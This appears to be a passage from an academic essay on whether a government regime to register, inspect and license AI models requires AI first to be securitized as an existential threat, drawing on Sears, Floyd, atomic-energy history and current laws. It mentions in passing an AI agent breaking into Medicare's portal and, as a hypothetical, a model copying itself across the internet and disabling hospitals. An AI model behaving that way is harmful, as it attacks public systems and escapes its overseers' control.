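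Another limit is that counting words shows what speakers claimed but not whether an audience accepted it, which the theory requires for securitization to succeed. The study is therefore evidence of securitizing moves but not of successful securitization. To establish success, researchers would need to compare what officials said with the votes, budgets and powers that followed. The study's texts also stop in 2024, before the break-ins of 2026.

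The study covers only the United States. Jinghan Zeng applied securitization theory to AI in China in a 2021 article. Farrand's *Promising security, delivering dependency* covers Europe, but it examines computer chips instead of AI models. The EU succeeded in presenting access to chips as a matter of survival, but this did not make a chip industry any faster to build. Governments that securitize AI could face a similar delay. They could issue a stop order overnight, but not train hundreds of inspectors or replace millions of chips that quickly.

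### When humanity is the thing to protect

Most securitization concerns states. Buzan and Wæver introduced the term macrosecuritization for cases in which the thing to be protected is larger, such as a civilisation or humanity. In their 2009 paper, *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, they recall the Copenhagen School's explanation for why such cases are less common. States can easily portray one another as threats, but someone who speaks for the whole world has trouble finding an audience because no world government exists to accept the claim and act on it.

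The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears wrote his doctoral dissertation on this difficulty, finishing it shortly before he died in March 2023. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces its abstract. Sears asked why states so often fail to act against dangers that could end civilisation or kill everyone. He argued that the great powers decide the matter between them, and that two security narratives compete for their attention, one about protecting humanity and the other about protecting the nation. When the national narrative prevails, each power fears its rivals more than the common danger.

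Sears named three factors that influence which narrative prevails: the stability of the balance of power, the strength and interests of the domestic groups promoting each narrative, and what political leaders believe about the threat. He studied the attempt to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

The thesis is plausible but hard to test. Sears counted an attempt at macrosecuritization as a failure only if states didn't do enough to reduce the danger. Every failure therefore leaves humanity exposed by definition, so the evidence has to show that the national narrative caused the failure. Rivalry between great powers could have caused both the narrative and the failure. Two governments close to war will talk about national security and will also refuse to disarm, and changing their vocabulary might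 do little to help. The balance of power, the first influence Sears lists, fits this explanation.

Biological weapons also complicate a simple version of the thesis. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states first dismantled their programmes for reasons of national security and only later negotiated the convention. The United States feared that its research would help its adversaries obtain such weapons, and concluded that it was safer if nobody had them, so national and human security supported each other.

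Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect the same to hold for some dangers from AI. A government that feared terrorists might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which would also make people in other countries safer. If it made AI companies protect their weights from Chinese spies, the weights would also be harder for criminals to steal. But a government that mainly wanted to beat a rival to more powerful AI would have reason to cut safety work and refuse limits. They conclude that how a government describes the danger and what it does about it matter more than whether it means to protect the nation or humanity.

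Treating AI as a security threat can lead to opposite policies. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop human-level AI faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, by contrast, has discussed worldwide surveillance to stop people from developing destructive technologies. Both ideas assume that AI or a similar technology is a matter of survival, but only the second would restrain anyone from building it.

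A government could also misuse the claim that it is protecting everyone. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether Sears's approach would safeguard humanity or globalise power. The question is fair because no outside power could check an authority that can override every state in the name of human survival.

### The failure to control atomic energy

The closest precedent for a worldwide AI regime is the failed attempt to place atomic energy under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the debate back to 1944, a year before the United States used the bomb on Hiroshima, so a complete lack of foresight does not explain the failure.

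In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, published a plan that David Lilienthal and a group of scientific and business advisers had drafted. It proposed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous stages of nuclear production, including uranium mining, and license safer activities. Lilienthal's group doubted that inspection alone would work if states kept control of the dangerous facilities.

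Bernard Baruch, President Truman's negotiator, presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. He added penalties for violators that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviet government wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed first, and it would not give up its veto. The negotiations were deadlocked by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

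Baruch's speech contains both narratives that Sears described. He opened by appealing to humanity's survival, telling the delegates that they had to choose between the living and the dead. But, as Fraser recounts in the *Journal of the British Academy*, he also declared that the United States had achieved the "absolute weapon". Fraser explains that people who thought like Baruch expected the only nuclear state to set the terms of the peace. A Soviet listener could reasonably have understood the speech as an offer to save the world on American terms.

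*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears's argument and uses the atomic bomb to explain how dangerous technologies become permanent. At first, many scientists and politicians called for international control of the bomb, but there was no consensus on how great a threat it posed. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies and alliances had come to depend on the weapons, and giving them up had become difficult. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects.

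Nuclear weapons also seemed to bring an immediate benefit, since many people believed they made major wars less frequent. Rendall, in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" because people alive now and in the near future get most of the benefit, while much of the expected harm falls on people in the distant future. A nuclear war is unlikely in any one year, so each government can leave the problem to its successor.

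Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, found that states in the debates of the 1940s and in the climate negotiations from 1987 to 1992 had a related habit of planning as though they would exist indefinitely. A warning that humanity may run out of time challenges that assumption, so policymakers tended to treat nuclear weapons as something the world could live with for ever.

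The history partly supports Sears, since American and Soviet leaders did fear each other more than they feared the bomb. But the deadlock also arose because one side had to go first, a problem that better rhetoric might not have solved. If the Americans disarmed before inspections worked, they risked facing a secret Soviet bomb, and if the Soviets accepted inspections first, they would give up their own programme while the Americans stayed armed. Even two governments that sincerely wanted to protect humanity would have had to solve this problem.

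An AI agreement might avoid part of the difficulty that negotiators faced in 1946 if states made it before any of them had a system that gave it a decisive military advantage, because nobody would yet have a weapon to surrender. But it would also face a new difficulty, because businesses and individuals already depend on AI models and investors have paid for many of the data centres, whereas the bomb had no customers. The Collingridge dilemma may therefore arise earlier for AI than it did for nuclear weapons.

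### The dispute over *Situational Awareness*

The most prominent argument for treating AI as a national security issue is *Situational Awareness*, an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI and later founded an AI investment firm. He expects AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argues that a country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons.

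Aschenbrenner recognizes the danger from AI itself. His position, which he calls "AGI realism", is that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead and that "we must not screw it up". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) He thinks the United States needs a lead to be cautious. A lead of one or two years would leave time for an extra six months of safety research at the most dangerous stage, but a lead of one or two months would not. He is especially afraid that China will steal the weights of a model that can do AI research, because the lead would then disappear overnight. He therefore wants much stricter security and a government-led effort, which he calls "the Project".

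Gideon Futerman, who draws heavily on Sears, considers Aschenbrenner's essay dangerous. He counted 31 uses of "national security" and only six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the risk AI poses to humanity. The counts show Aschenbrenner's emphasis but are weak evidence that he is wrong. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also classify the essay as national, threat-based securitization, but they thank Futerman for comments on their article, so their support isn't wholly independent.

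Futerman mainly objects that Aschenbrenner helps create the race he describes. If American leaders believe that survival depends on having superintelligence first, Chinese leaders will have good reason to believe the same, and each side's preparations will confirm the other's fears. He adds that Aschenbrenner's argument is circular, because the essay dismisses a pause in AI development as "clearly not the way" and then justifies the Project on the grounds that a pause is impossible.

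His most persuasive point is that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if the leading country slows down when it matters, and governments that think they are in a race are bad at noticing when they are ahead. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme it was meant to beat had failed. Later, many Americans believed in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that didn't exist. To use its lead for safety, the United States would have to persuade officials to stop after spending years convincing them that speed meant survival. By then, the scientists most likely to argue for stopping might have little influence, like those who urged restraint with the bomb.

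Futerman also thinks Aschenbrenner underestimates the risk of war. If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, a country that saw its rival getting close to building it would have a strong motive to attack the rival's data centres first. The same fear might instead persuade both countries to agree on a halt, provided each could verify what the other was doing. This would be hard, because methods for checking what chips have computed are unfinished.

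Futerman also suggested that superintelligence might be so expensive that only a government project could pay for it, in which case states could pause by not starting one. This argument has held up less well, because private companies have kept financing larger training runs. A pause would now require governments to stop work already under way.

He is also less convincing about his alternative, which is to persuade the great powers that AI threatens all of humanity. He admits that success is not guaranteed, but argues that this approach has a better record, with partial successes on the ozone layer, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons. The biological weapons example also gives Aschenbrenner a good reply. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme for years. A country that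 stopped developing AI because it trusted a similar treaty could fall far behind.

Futerman acknowledges that time is also a problem, because diplomats may not be able to finish an agreement if superintelligence is only a few years away. He answers that the Americans drew up and negotiated the Baruch Plan in about a year and that a temporary pause could give diplomats more time. But the Baruch Plan failed, so it shows only that governments can negotiate quickly.

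The two men agree at least on better protection for model weights. Aschenbrenner wants it as part of a national effort to stay ahead of China. Futerman thinks governments could require it through ordinary politics, without first declaring AI a matter of national survival.

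## Whether such a regime requires AI to be securitized first

A government could order companies to guard their model weights without persuading anyone that AI threatens the nation's survival, but it may not be able to introduce a full regime that way. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells write that a framework in which a government or an international agency registers, monitors and controls all AI systems above a certain capability "would likely require a prior securitization of AI".

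They don't spell out their reasons. A reconstruction of the argument might run:

1. A full regime forces companies to disclose secrets, lets officials inspect private work and prohibits some research.
2. These measures go beyond what ordinary politics grants a government.
3. States take such measures only after an audience has accepted that something threatens survival.
4. A full regime for AI therefore presupposes the securitization of AI.

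Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells don't apply the claim to every AI rule. They think the reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 order fit easily within "normal politics", because drug makers and airlines already have similar duties. But they also classify the order's language as securitizing, in the milder sense that it treats AI as a security risk to manage. By their account, officials can describe AI as a security matter and still ask for ordinary measures.

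Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, cited by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, predicted in 2017 that AI's importance for national security would lead governments to consider extraordinary measures, as they did in the early nuclear decades. This comes close to claiming that such a regime requires AI to be securitized first, but it only predicts what follows once officials see AI as a security matter. Governments might still adopt the same measures for other reasons.

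### What "require" could mean

The claim could mean that a full regime without securitization is impossible by definition, just as nobody can be divorced without having been married. Premises 2 and 3 would then have to hold without exception, and a single legislature that adopted the regime as an ordinary safety law would refute the claim. If a defender answered that passing such a law proves the legislature had accepted a threat to survival, no event could count against the claim, and it would no longer be a claim about how politics works. This reading also fails to account for force, since a dictator could seize the data centres of Corvane, the invented developer, without persuading anyone.

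More plausibly, securitization usually causes such regimes. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells seem to mean this, since they use the word "likely". Premise 2 then needs to be only roughly true, and premise 3 becomes a historical generalisation that allows a few exceptions. The evidence must instead show that the threat was accepted before the law was passed, and that the law would probably have failed without that acceptance.

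The claim could also be about legitimacy, meaning that a government has no right to impose the regime without securitizing AI, even if it is able to. Premise 3 would then be about what states should do, and past laws could not refute it, because the governments that passed them may have acted wrongly.

### What ordinary politics already allows

Registration is the easiest level to assess. Hadfield traces it to medieval guilds, which recorded who was allowed to practise a trade, and notes that doctors and lawyers can lose their registration today if they break professional standards. Ordinary politics therefore allows governments to make registration a condition of doing business. It also allows them to compel disclosure of secrets, as long as officials keep them confidential. Hadfield gives the example of tax officials, who see commercial details that the public does not.

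The United States already monitors some industries without relying on a claim that they threaten the nation's survival. American law has required federal inspectors in slaughterhouses since 1906, and examiners work inside the largest banks. Monitoring how people use AI would be a bigger step than inspecting a developer's training records, because chat logs contain information about millions of customers.

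Governments also license products. After a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, Congress required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress made official approval compulsory. Requiring a licence to release an AI model would extend this established practice in American law to software for the first time.

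A ban on unlicensed training is harder to fit into ordinary politics, because it prohibits research before anyone knows whether the result will be harmful. A drug company, by contrast, may invent a molecule without asking permission. But ordinary politics has produced at least one close parallel, the United Kingdom's 1990 law making it a crime to carry out research on human embryos without a licence. Parliament passed it after years of argument about ethics rather than survival. Embryo research was a small field, however, with far less money and political influence than the AI industry, so the law shows that such a ban is possible but not that it would be easy to repeat.

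Regulators issue stop orders too. In March 2019 the American aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes abroad. Aviation has nearly all the parts of a full regime: officials register aircraft, certify designs, inspect airlines and can ground a whole model. The main part missing is a ban on designing an aircraft without permission.

Floyd (2019), in *States, last resort and the obligation to securitize*, gives another reason to doubt premise 2. She defines ordinary politics as dealing with a threat through the normal political process, including criminal law, without emergency measures. By that definition, Congress could make unlicensed training a crime and still be practising ordinary politics, as long as police and courts enforced the law in the usual way.

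Whether a measure is extraordinary therefore depends partly on how a government uses it. An order to stop Corvane's model looks ordinary if an official must publish reasons and a judge can overturn it within days, but exceptional if the reasons are secret, nobody can appeal and the order never expires. Premise 2 treats inspection and prohibition as exceptional in themselves, which is false as a general claim. The premise is more plausible for licences to train models and for the monitoring of private use.

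### What prompted earlier laws

Before 1926, an American could build an aeroplane and sell rides in it without federal permission. The Air Commerce Act of that year required owners to register aircraft used in interstate commerce, and introduced airworthiness certificates and federal pilot licences. Congress wanted to make flying safe enough to become a business. Crashes had frightened passengers and insurers, and much of the industry wanted federal rules so that the public would trust it. Defence played some part, since a dispute over military air power had led President Coolidge to appoint an advisory board the year before, but the board wanted civil aviation handled separately, under the Department of Commerce.

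The laws on dangerous pathogens had a different origin. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a supplier in Maryland. Prosecutors charged him with fraud because owning the bacteria was legal. Congress responded in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of April 1996, passed a year after the Oklahoma City bombing. Under the resulting rules, laboratories had to register with the government if they sent or received listed pathogens, but not if they only stored them.

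In the autumn of 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September, letters containing anthrax killed five people. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 extended an earlier law's registration requirement to laboratories that only possessed the listed pathogens, and added background checks on people with access to them. Terrorism clearly drove both laws, and by 2002 many American leaders were describing it as a threat to the nation's way of life. The laws support the idea that securitization can lead to registration, but they don't show that registration requires it, since aircraft owners had been registering for decades without it.

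The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the best precedent for the argument that securitization must come first. Within a year of Hiroshima, Congress gave the government ownership of all fissionable material and of nearly every plant that could produce it. The law's secrecy rules covered information about nuclear weapons no matter who discovered it, and a person who passed it on to harm the United States could face execution. Few peacetime laws have taken so much research out of private hands, and it is hard to imagine Congress passing this one if members had not seen what the bomb could do.

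Even so, the 1946 law is an imperfect guide to AI. The government had built the bomb itself, in secret, so Congress had no large private nuclear industry to take over. Congress also debated the law for months in the ordinary way, mostly over whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge. In 1954 it relaxed the monopoly and let private companies own reactors under licence, so licensing remained after the most severe controls on nuclear power had gone.

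These few cases are all laws that passed, so they can't show how often governments tried and failed. But they suggest a better generalisation than premise 3: legislatures often impose strict rules after visible harm, whether or not anyone believes that survival is at stake. Crashes, a poisoned medicine and a handful of letters were enough to prompt such rules. If that is right, a serious AI accident could lead to licensing through ordinary safety politics, while an argument about extinction with no example to illustrate it might achieve much less.

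### What the AI laws show

Under premise 3, securitization is necessary for strong measures. A counterexample would be a strong measure that a government adopted without securitizing the issue. A government that securitized AI and then did nothing would show only that securitization is not sufficient, which is consistent with premise 3.

New York is a clear case of registration without securitization. Davis Wright Tremaine recount that Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 while complaining that its broad duties lacked "adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, which she signed the following March. Governors and legislators bargain over ordinary bills in much the same way. In the findings in the New York State Senate text, the legislature mentions possible "catastrophic risks" and asks developers to take care in proportion to them, but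 it names no enemy and claims no emergency. The law's definition of a catastrophe also falls far short of a threat to the state's survival.

If the language of risk counted as a mild form of securitization, nearly every safety law would satisfy premise 3, and the premise would no longer distinguish AI from ordinary products. The more serious limit on the New York case is that the state asked for very little. A legislature that will collect names and addresses by ordinary procedure might still refuse to authorise inspections or bans.

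The European Union went further. Its original 2021 proposal for the AI Act followed the pattern of product-safety law, as Hadfield notes. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) criticizes existing AI rules for treating separate problems such as consumer safety, privacy and discrimination, and finds none that addresses AI as an existential threat. Yet under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. This power is close to a stop order, and the EU created it through ordinary legislation.

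Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, would dispute the use of the EU as a counterexample, because they hold that the EU, the United States and China have all securitized AI, and that each then turned the threat into the kind of administration it already had. They mapped which terms appear close together in official texts from the three governments between 2023 and 2025. In the EU's texts, the terms with the strongest links to other well-connected terms were about certification. "Conformity assessment" scored 0.455, and "notified body", an outside organisation that certifies products, scored 0.451. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product that officials can certify.

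Their maps support the first conclusion much better than the second. Like the word counts by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, the maps can't show that an audience accepted that there was a threat, and Guo and Zhang assume this instead of testing it. The evidence from timing is also mixed. The EU proposed the Act two years before the 2023 warnings about extinction, but it was still negotiating the rules on general-purpose models when those warnings spread, so the warnings may have helped those rules pass. And if Guo and Zhang are right that all three governments securitized AI, securitization would explain very little about how strict a government becomes, because the result was certification in Europe, loose risk management in the United States and control of online content in China.

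Security language need not lead to compulsory rules, as President Trump's order of June 2026 shows. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump promises to confront "any and all threats to our country", gives new work to the Department of War, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security, and tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But he keeps testing voluntary and rules out compulsory licensing. He had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he feared that a similar policy would weaken the country's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

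The order is evidence that talking about security does not by itself lead to government control of AI. Fear of falling behind even gave Trump a reason to leave developers alone. The order is weaker evidence about full securitization, because he never asked an audience for exceptional powers over AI companies.

Two current proposals would require federal approval before an AI model is released, but for different reasons. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models for 30 days, or up to 60 with an extension, and would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, developers could release the model. Gottheimer defends the bill as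 national security oversight. Representative Jayapal's charter plan grew out of older worries about corporate power. Broadband Breakfast reports that in 2021 she introduced a bill to stop dominant online platforms from owning businesses that create conflicts of interest.

Neither proposal is law, so they show only that politicians can argue for licensing with or without citing a security threat. If Congress passed Gottheimer's bill and ignored Jayapal's, that would somewhat strengthen the case that licensing usually results from securitization.

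Voters have meanwhile restricted the AI industry directly. Crowell & Moring count more than 40 ballot measures against data centres that passed in 2026, when the public was worried about how much energy and water the centres use. These measures prohibit data centres that AI companies badly want to build, and they had little to do with fears for national survival. But they don't limit what a company can train in the data centres it already has.

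Commercial AI may also be difficult to securitize. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max 2025) argues that people judge familiar things by their own experience and distant ones by abstract stories about danger. Europeans who use Chinese technology without trouble, for example, may not accept American warnings about it. Similarly, someone who uses Corvane's model to plan meals may find it hard to see it as a threat to humanity. Max relies on an analogy with trade between Europe and Russia, not a survey, so this is a hypothesis. If it is correct, governments might securitize military AI but leave commercial models to ordinary regulators. They could not then use securitization to establish a regime that covers *all* systems above a threshold.

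### Registers that come first

The government could build the regime before people accept the threat, which is the reverse of the order the argument assumes. Hadfield describes a register as a "seed crystal" for any agencies that the evidence later justifies. Suppose three developers report that their models can design a dangerous virus. Officials could take those reports to a legislature that had dismissed the same warning from campaigners.

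New York has a modest version of this mechanism, because its AI office can recommend changes to the law in its yearly report on incidents. The pathogen laws developed in a similar way, though the change was prompted by a gap in the first register. After the anthrax letters, investigators could not get a full list of the laboratories holding anthrax from the 1996 register, because it covered only those that had transferred it. Congress closed that gap in 2002.

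On this account, registration would come before securitization, which might still come before licences and bans. The evidence could also calm people down, since a few years of unremarkable reports would make it harder for a president to claim that AI was about to disable the country.

Scholars of the Paris School would object to asking whether securitization or registration comes first, because they think compiling a register can itself be a security practice. Guo and Zhang offer some support for this view from China, where "filing", the term for registering an algorithm, is among the words most closely tied to *anquan*, which means both safety and security. New York's AI office can also extend its reporting duties by regulation, without another vote in the legislature.

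This objection is a useful warning about how registers change, but it doesn't show that AI must be securitized first. If registering something is the same as securitizing it, a register can't need a *prior* securitization. The Paris School view also risks counting too much as securitization, because officials keep lists of cars and hairdressers as well. It is more convincing when applied to who uses a list and for what. The NSA's classified sorting of AI models fits the description well, but a page of company names at New York's financial regulator so far does not.

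### Whether acceptance makes the powers legitimate

Floyd's work bears most directly on the claim about legitimacy. She adapts the rules of just war to ask when securitization is morally right. In her theory, the threat must be real, the thing under threat must deserve protection, and the expected good must outweigh the expected harm. An audience's agreement is therefore not enough, because audiences sometimes believe false alarms. If Congress gave a president emergency powers over Corvane after a misleading briefing, those powers would be wrong under her theory.

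Floyd also asks when a state has a duty to securitize, and compares three versions of last resort. The strictest requires the state to exhaust every alternative first, which is practically impossible because somebody can always suggest another. The loosest requires only that emergency measures be the best option, so the state would have a duty to use them if they had a 51 per cent chance of success and ordinary politics had a 49 per cent chance. Floyd prefers a middle version, in which the state must first have tried the plausible ordinary measures at least once and seen them fail.

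Applied to AI, the middle version reverses premise 3 for the lower levels of intervention. Registration, reporting and inspections are the ordinary measures a government would have to try before it could claim a duty to go beyond ordinary politics. Floyd admits that people may be harmed while the state tries milder options. The delay could matter a great deal with a technology that changes in months. She also concedes that scholars haven't agreed on which alternatives count or how long a state should try them.

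Legitimacy can also come from sources other than the acceptance of a threat. A law has a good claim to legitimacy if a legislature has debated it, courts can review it, and voters can punish the legislators who passed it at the next election. A government needs to claim an emergency as well mainly when it wants to escape those checks. A licensing law wouldn't be illegitimate just because Corvane's shareholders hated it.

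### How far the argument holds

The table applies these points to each level of intervention.

| Level | Closest ordinary precedent | Does it need securitization first? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and reporting | Aircraft; New York's AI law | No |
| Monitoring of developers | Slaughterhouses and banks | No |
| Monitoring of private use | No close one | Probably, if officials read what people write |
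| Licence to release | Medicines | No, though it may take a disaster |
| Licence to train | British embryo research | Not strictly, but it would make adoption much likelier |
| Stop order | Grounded aircraft; the EU's power to seek a recall | No, if courts can review it; more likely if they can't |
| Full regime in one country | Aviation, apart from its freedom to design | Not by definition, but it is a likely cause |
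| Full regime worldwide | None | Very probably |

A full regime does not logically require AI to be securitized first. Precedents show this for some levels of the regime, and nothing in its definition makes securitization necessary at the others. The argument that securitization is needed in practice gets stronger as the measures reach further into research and private life. The need for it also depends on how fast a government moves. A state that started with a register, then added inspections after one incident and licences after another, could reach a full regime in fifteen years without ever declaring that survival was at stake. A state that wanted the same regime by next summer would almost certainly have to make that claim, because companies, courts and opposition parties would otherwise have time to resist.

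The argument that AI must be securitized first is most convincing for a worldwide regime, because no ordinary domestic procedure can make rival states accept each other's inspectors. Fear for survival may be the only motive strong enough to do that, but it did not save the Baruch Plan in 1946.

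## When each level of intervention is justified

Even when a government can introduce registration, inspections and licences through ordinary legislation, these measures should at least do more good than harm. Emergency powers need a stricter test because they remove protections that people normally rely on.

### Weighing benefit against burden

Courts in Germany and the EU, among others, use a test called proportionality to judge measures that restrict people's freedom. The measure must have a legitimate aim and be suitable, meaning that it advances that aim. It must also be necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work as well, and its benefit must justify its burden.

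Protecting outsiders from severe harm is clearly a legitimate aim, but suitability is harder to show. A list of company names would be suitable for a more modest aim, such as telling officials whom to call, but it would not have stopped an agent from breaking into Medicare's portal. To show that inspections are necessary, a government would have to explain why a reporting duty isn't enough. It could point out that METR, working inside Anthropic, found that the company's public risk report understated how much its research was speeding up.

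Officials can sometimes put the final comparison into numbers. Suppose a register costs the government and companies $50 million a year. It pays for itself if:

reduction in the yearly chance of a loss × size of the loss ≥ $50 million

For a loss of $1 billion, the register would have to lower the yearly chance of the loss by 5 percentage points, for example from 12 to 7 per cent. For a loss of $100 billion, a reduction of 0.05 percentage points would be enough. A register alone is unlikely to achieve the larger reduction, because a company can't report a danger it hasn't noticed. The smaller reduction is more plausible, but nobody could confirm from experience that the chance of a rare disaster had fallen from 1 per cent to 0.95 per cent.

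The table extends the example to other measures. All the costs are invented and based on the assumption that each month without a new model costs its developer and customers $500 million.

| Measure | Cost | Reduction needed for a $1 billion loss | Reduction needed for a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | $50 million a year | 5 points | 0.05 points |
| Inspectors inside the largest developers | $500 million a year | 50 points | 0.5 points |
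| Licences that delay ten models by two months each | $10 billion a year | Impossible | 10 points |
| Order stopping one model for 45 days | $750 million once | 75 points | 0.75 points |

Licensing is expensive mainly because of the delay. If the authority decided each case within a week, licensing would cost about $1.2 billion a year, and the reduction needed for the larger loss would fall to 1.2 points. A binding deadline for decisions could therefore matter as much as the licensing standard.

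The last row raises a doubt about the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill, which both define a catastrophe partly as damage of more than $1 billion. For damage just above that amount, a full 45-day stop would rarely be worth its monetary cost, but a narrow order requiring one extra safeguard might be.

A calculation in money leaves out deaths and doesn't show that Corvane, the invented developer, would collect the profits while strangers bore much of the risk. It is also unreliable for human extinction. If that loss is valued at $1,000 trillion, the $10 billion licensing scheme breaks even when it lowers the yearly chance of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point. Nobody can estimate so small a change, so supporters could use the calculation to justify almost any burden. The limits have to come instead from the requirement of necessity and from rights that officials may not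 override.

### Floyd's rules for emergency measures

In *The Morality of Security* (2019), Floyd developed a test for governments that want to go beyond ordinary politics. She wanted to make securitization rarer and less harmful, much as the just war tradition tries to restrain war. Her test applies only to exceptional measures, which most reasonable people would normally reject because they risk harm or violence.

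Floyd summarises her criteria in *The morality of security* (Floyd, Loader and colleagues, 2022), a symposium on the book. A government may start to securitize an issue only if:

1. a real danger threatens, with a sufficiently high probability, the survival or essential character of a political or social order, an ecosystem, a species or individual people;
2. the thing under threat deserves protection because it meets basic human needs;
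3. the government sincerely intends to protect it;
4. the expected good is greater than the expected harm;
5. emergency measures have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

Under the fourth criterion, only removing the threat counts as a benefit. A president who seized Corvane's data centres to prevent a catastrophe could not also count a commercial lead over China.

Under the second criterion, human beings always deserve protection, but in Floyd's view a state does only if it is democratic, because only democracies protect people's autonomy. An authoritarian government could therefore use emergency measures to save its people from a dangerous model, but not to save its own rule. Any worldwide regime would need such governments as members, and some of them might use the measures to protect their rule anyway.

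Once the emergency begins, officials must aim their measures only at the threat that prompted them. If Congress let the president halt models that could design pathogens, he could not use that power against a chatbot that criticized him. The measures must also be effective, do as little harm as possible, and respect certain human rights.

A government must end justified measures when the threat has gone, and unjustified ones immediately. Ideally, it should announce this publicly, and it should repair the damage to avoid provoking more fear and retaliation. For Corvane, repair might mean that officials return its weights and delete their copies of its customers' records. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this rule by requiring orders to be lifted once the risk has passed, while the AI Kill Switch Act's orders have no expiry date.

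New York's register doesn't need to pass Floyd's test, because it belongs to ordinary politics. But in *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, a chapter of her 2024 book *The Duty to Secure*, she adds that ordinary politics does not use the military or the traditional security establishment. The voluntary federal scheme therefore fits neither ordinary politics nor securitization. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, decides which models it covers, but no reasonable person would call voluntary testing an exceptional harm.

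### Each level under two assumptions

How much a government may do depends on how bad the harm could be. The table considers two cases. In the first, models like Corvane's largest could cause crimes and accidents that kill dozens of people or cost billions of dollars, but nothing worse. In the second, there is good evidence that they could destroy human society. The table applies proportionality to ordinary measures and Floyd's criteria to exceptional ones.

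| Level | Serious but limited harm | Threat to survival |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and reporting | Justified if the forms are short and officials use them | Justified, but far from sufficient |
| Monitoring of developers | Justified for the largest, mainly through audits | Justified, with inspectors who have full access |
| Monitoring of private use | Only for particular suspects, with a warrant | Only for uses closely tied to the threat, and for a limited time |
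| Licensing | Justified for releasing models with specific dangerous abilities, with a deadline for decisions | Justified for training as well as release |
| Stop orders | Justified for one model, with prompt review by a court | Justified for a whole class of models, if the order would reduce the danger |

Floyd's theory can allow emergency measures even when the harm is limited, because her first criterion includes threats to the survival of individual people. Rataj (2022) reports in *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory* that Floyd considers al-Qaeda an existential threat to individuals in the West so long as it can recruit. By that reasoning, a model that could help someone kill 50 people might count too. Whether emergency powers are justified therefore depends mainly on the fourth and fifth criteria. Audits, release licences and court orders would probably control such a model about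 as well as emergency powers, with less harm, so the emergency powers would fail the comparison.

If survival is at stake, the fifth criterion, a reasonable chance of success, becomes the main obstacle. Halting every large American training run would do little good if developers elsewhere soon built the same systems. Ordering the withdrawal of a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers would achieve even less. Floyd explains in the symposium that the chance of success is relative, so a government may use a measure that will probably fail, provided every milder option is more likely to fail. The measure must still do more good than harm.

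### When securitization becomes a duty

Under her 2019 theory, a government may act if all five criteria are met, but it is not obliged to. For a duty to act, her later book keeps the first four criteria and replaces the fifth with last resort, which requires that ordinary measures have already failed.

The philosopher Kieran Oberman challenges this gap between permission and duty in a similar argument about war. If an emergency measure is the best option, a government seems to do wrong by choosing something worse. Floyd replies that a forecast is too uncertain to oblige a government to use the emergency measure. Trying the alternatives first provides better evidence and may partly solve the problem. She adds that governments have limited resources. If a state predicted that emergency measures would work best against ten threats but had the resources for only five, it would learn which five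 needed them by trying milder options first.

An exception applies when the evidence is already clear. A country under attack from ballistic missiles need not try diplomacy before shooting them down. Similarly, if Corvane's model were copying itself across the internet and disabling hospitals, the government would not have to pass a reporting law first and wait to see whether it worked. Floyd (2024) argues in *States and the Obligation to Securitize* that once these conditions are met, a state has an overriding duty to protect the people inside its territory.

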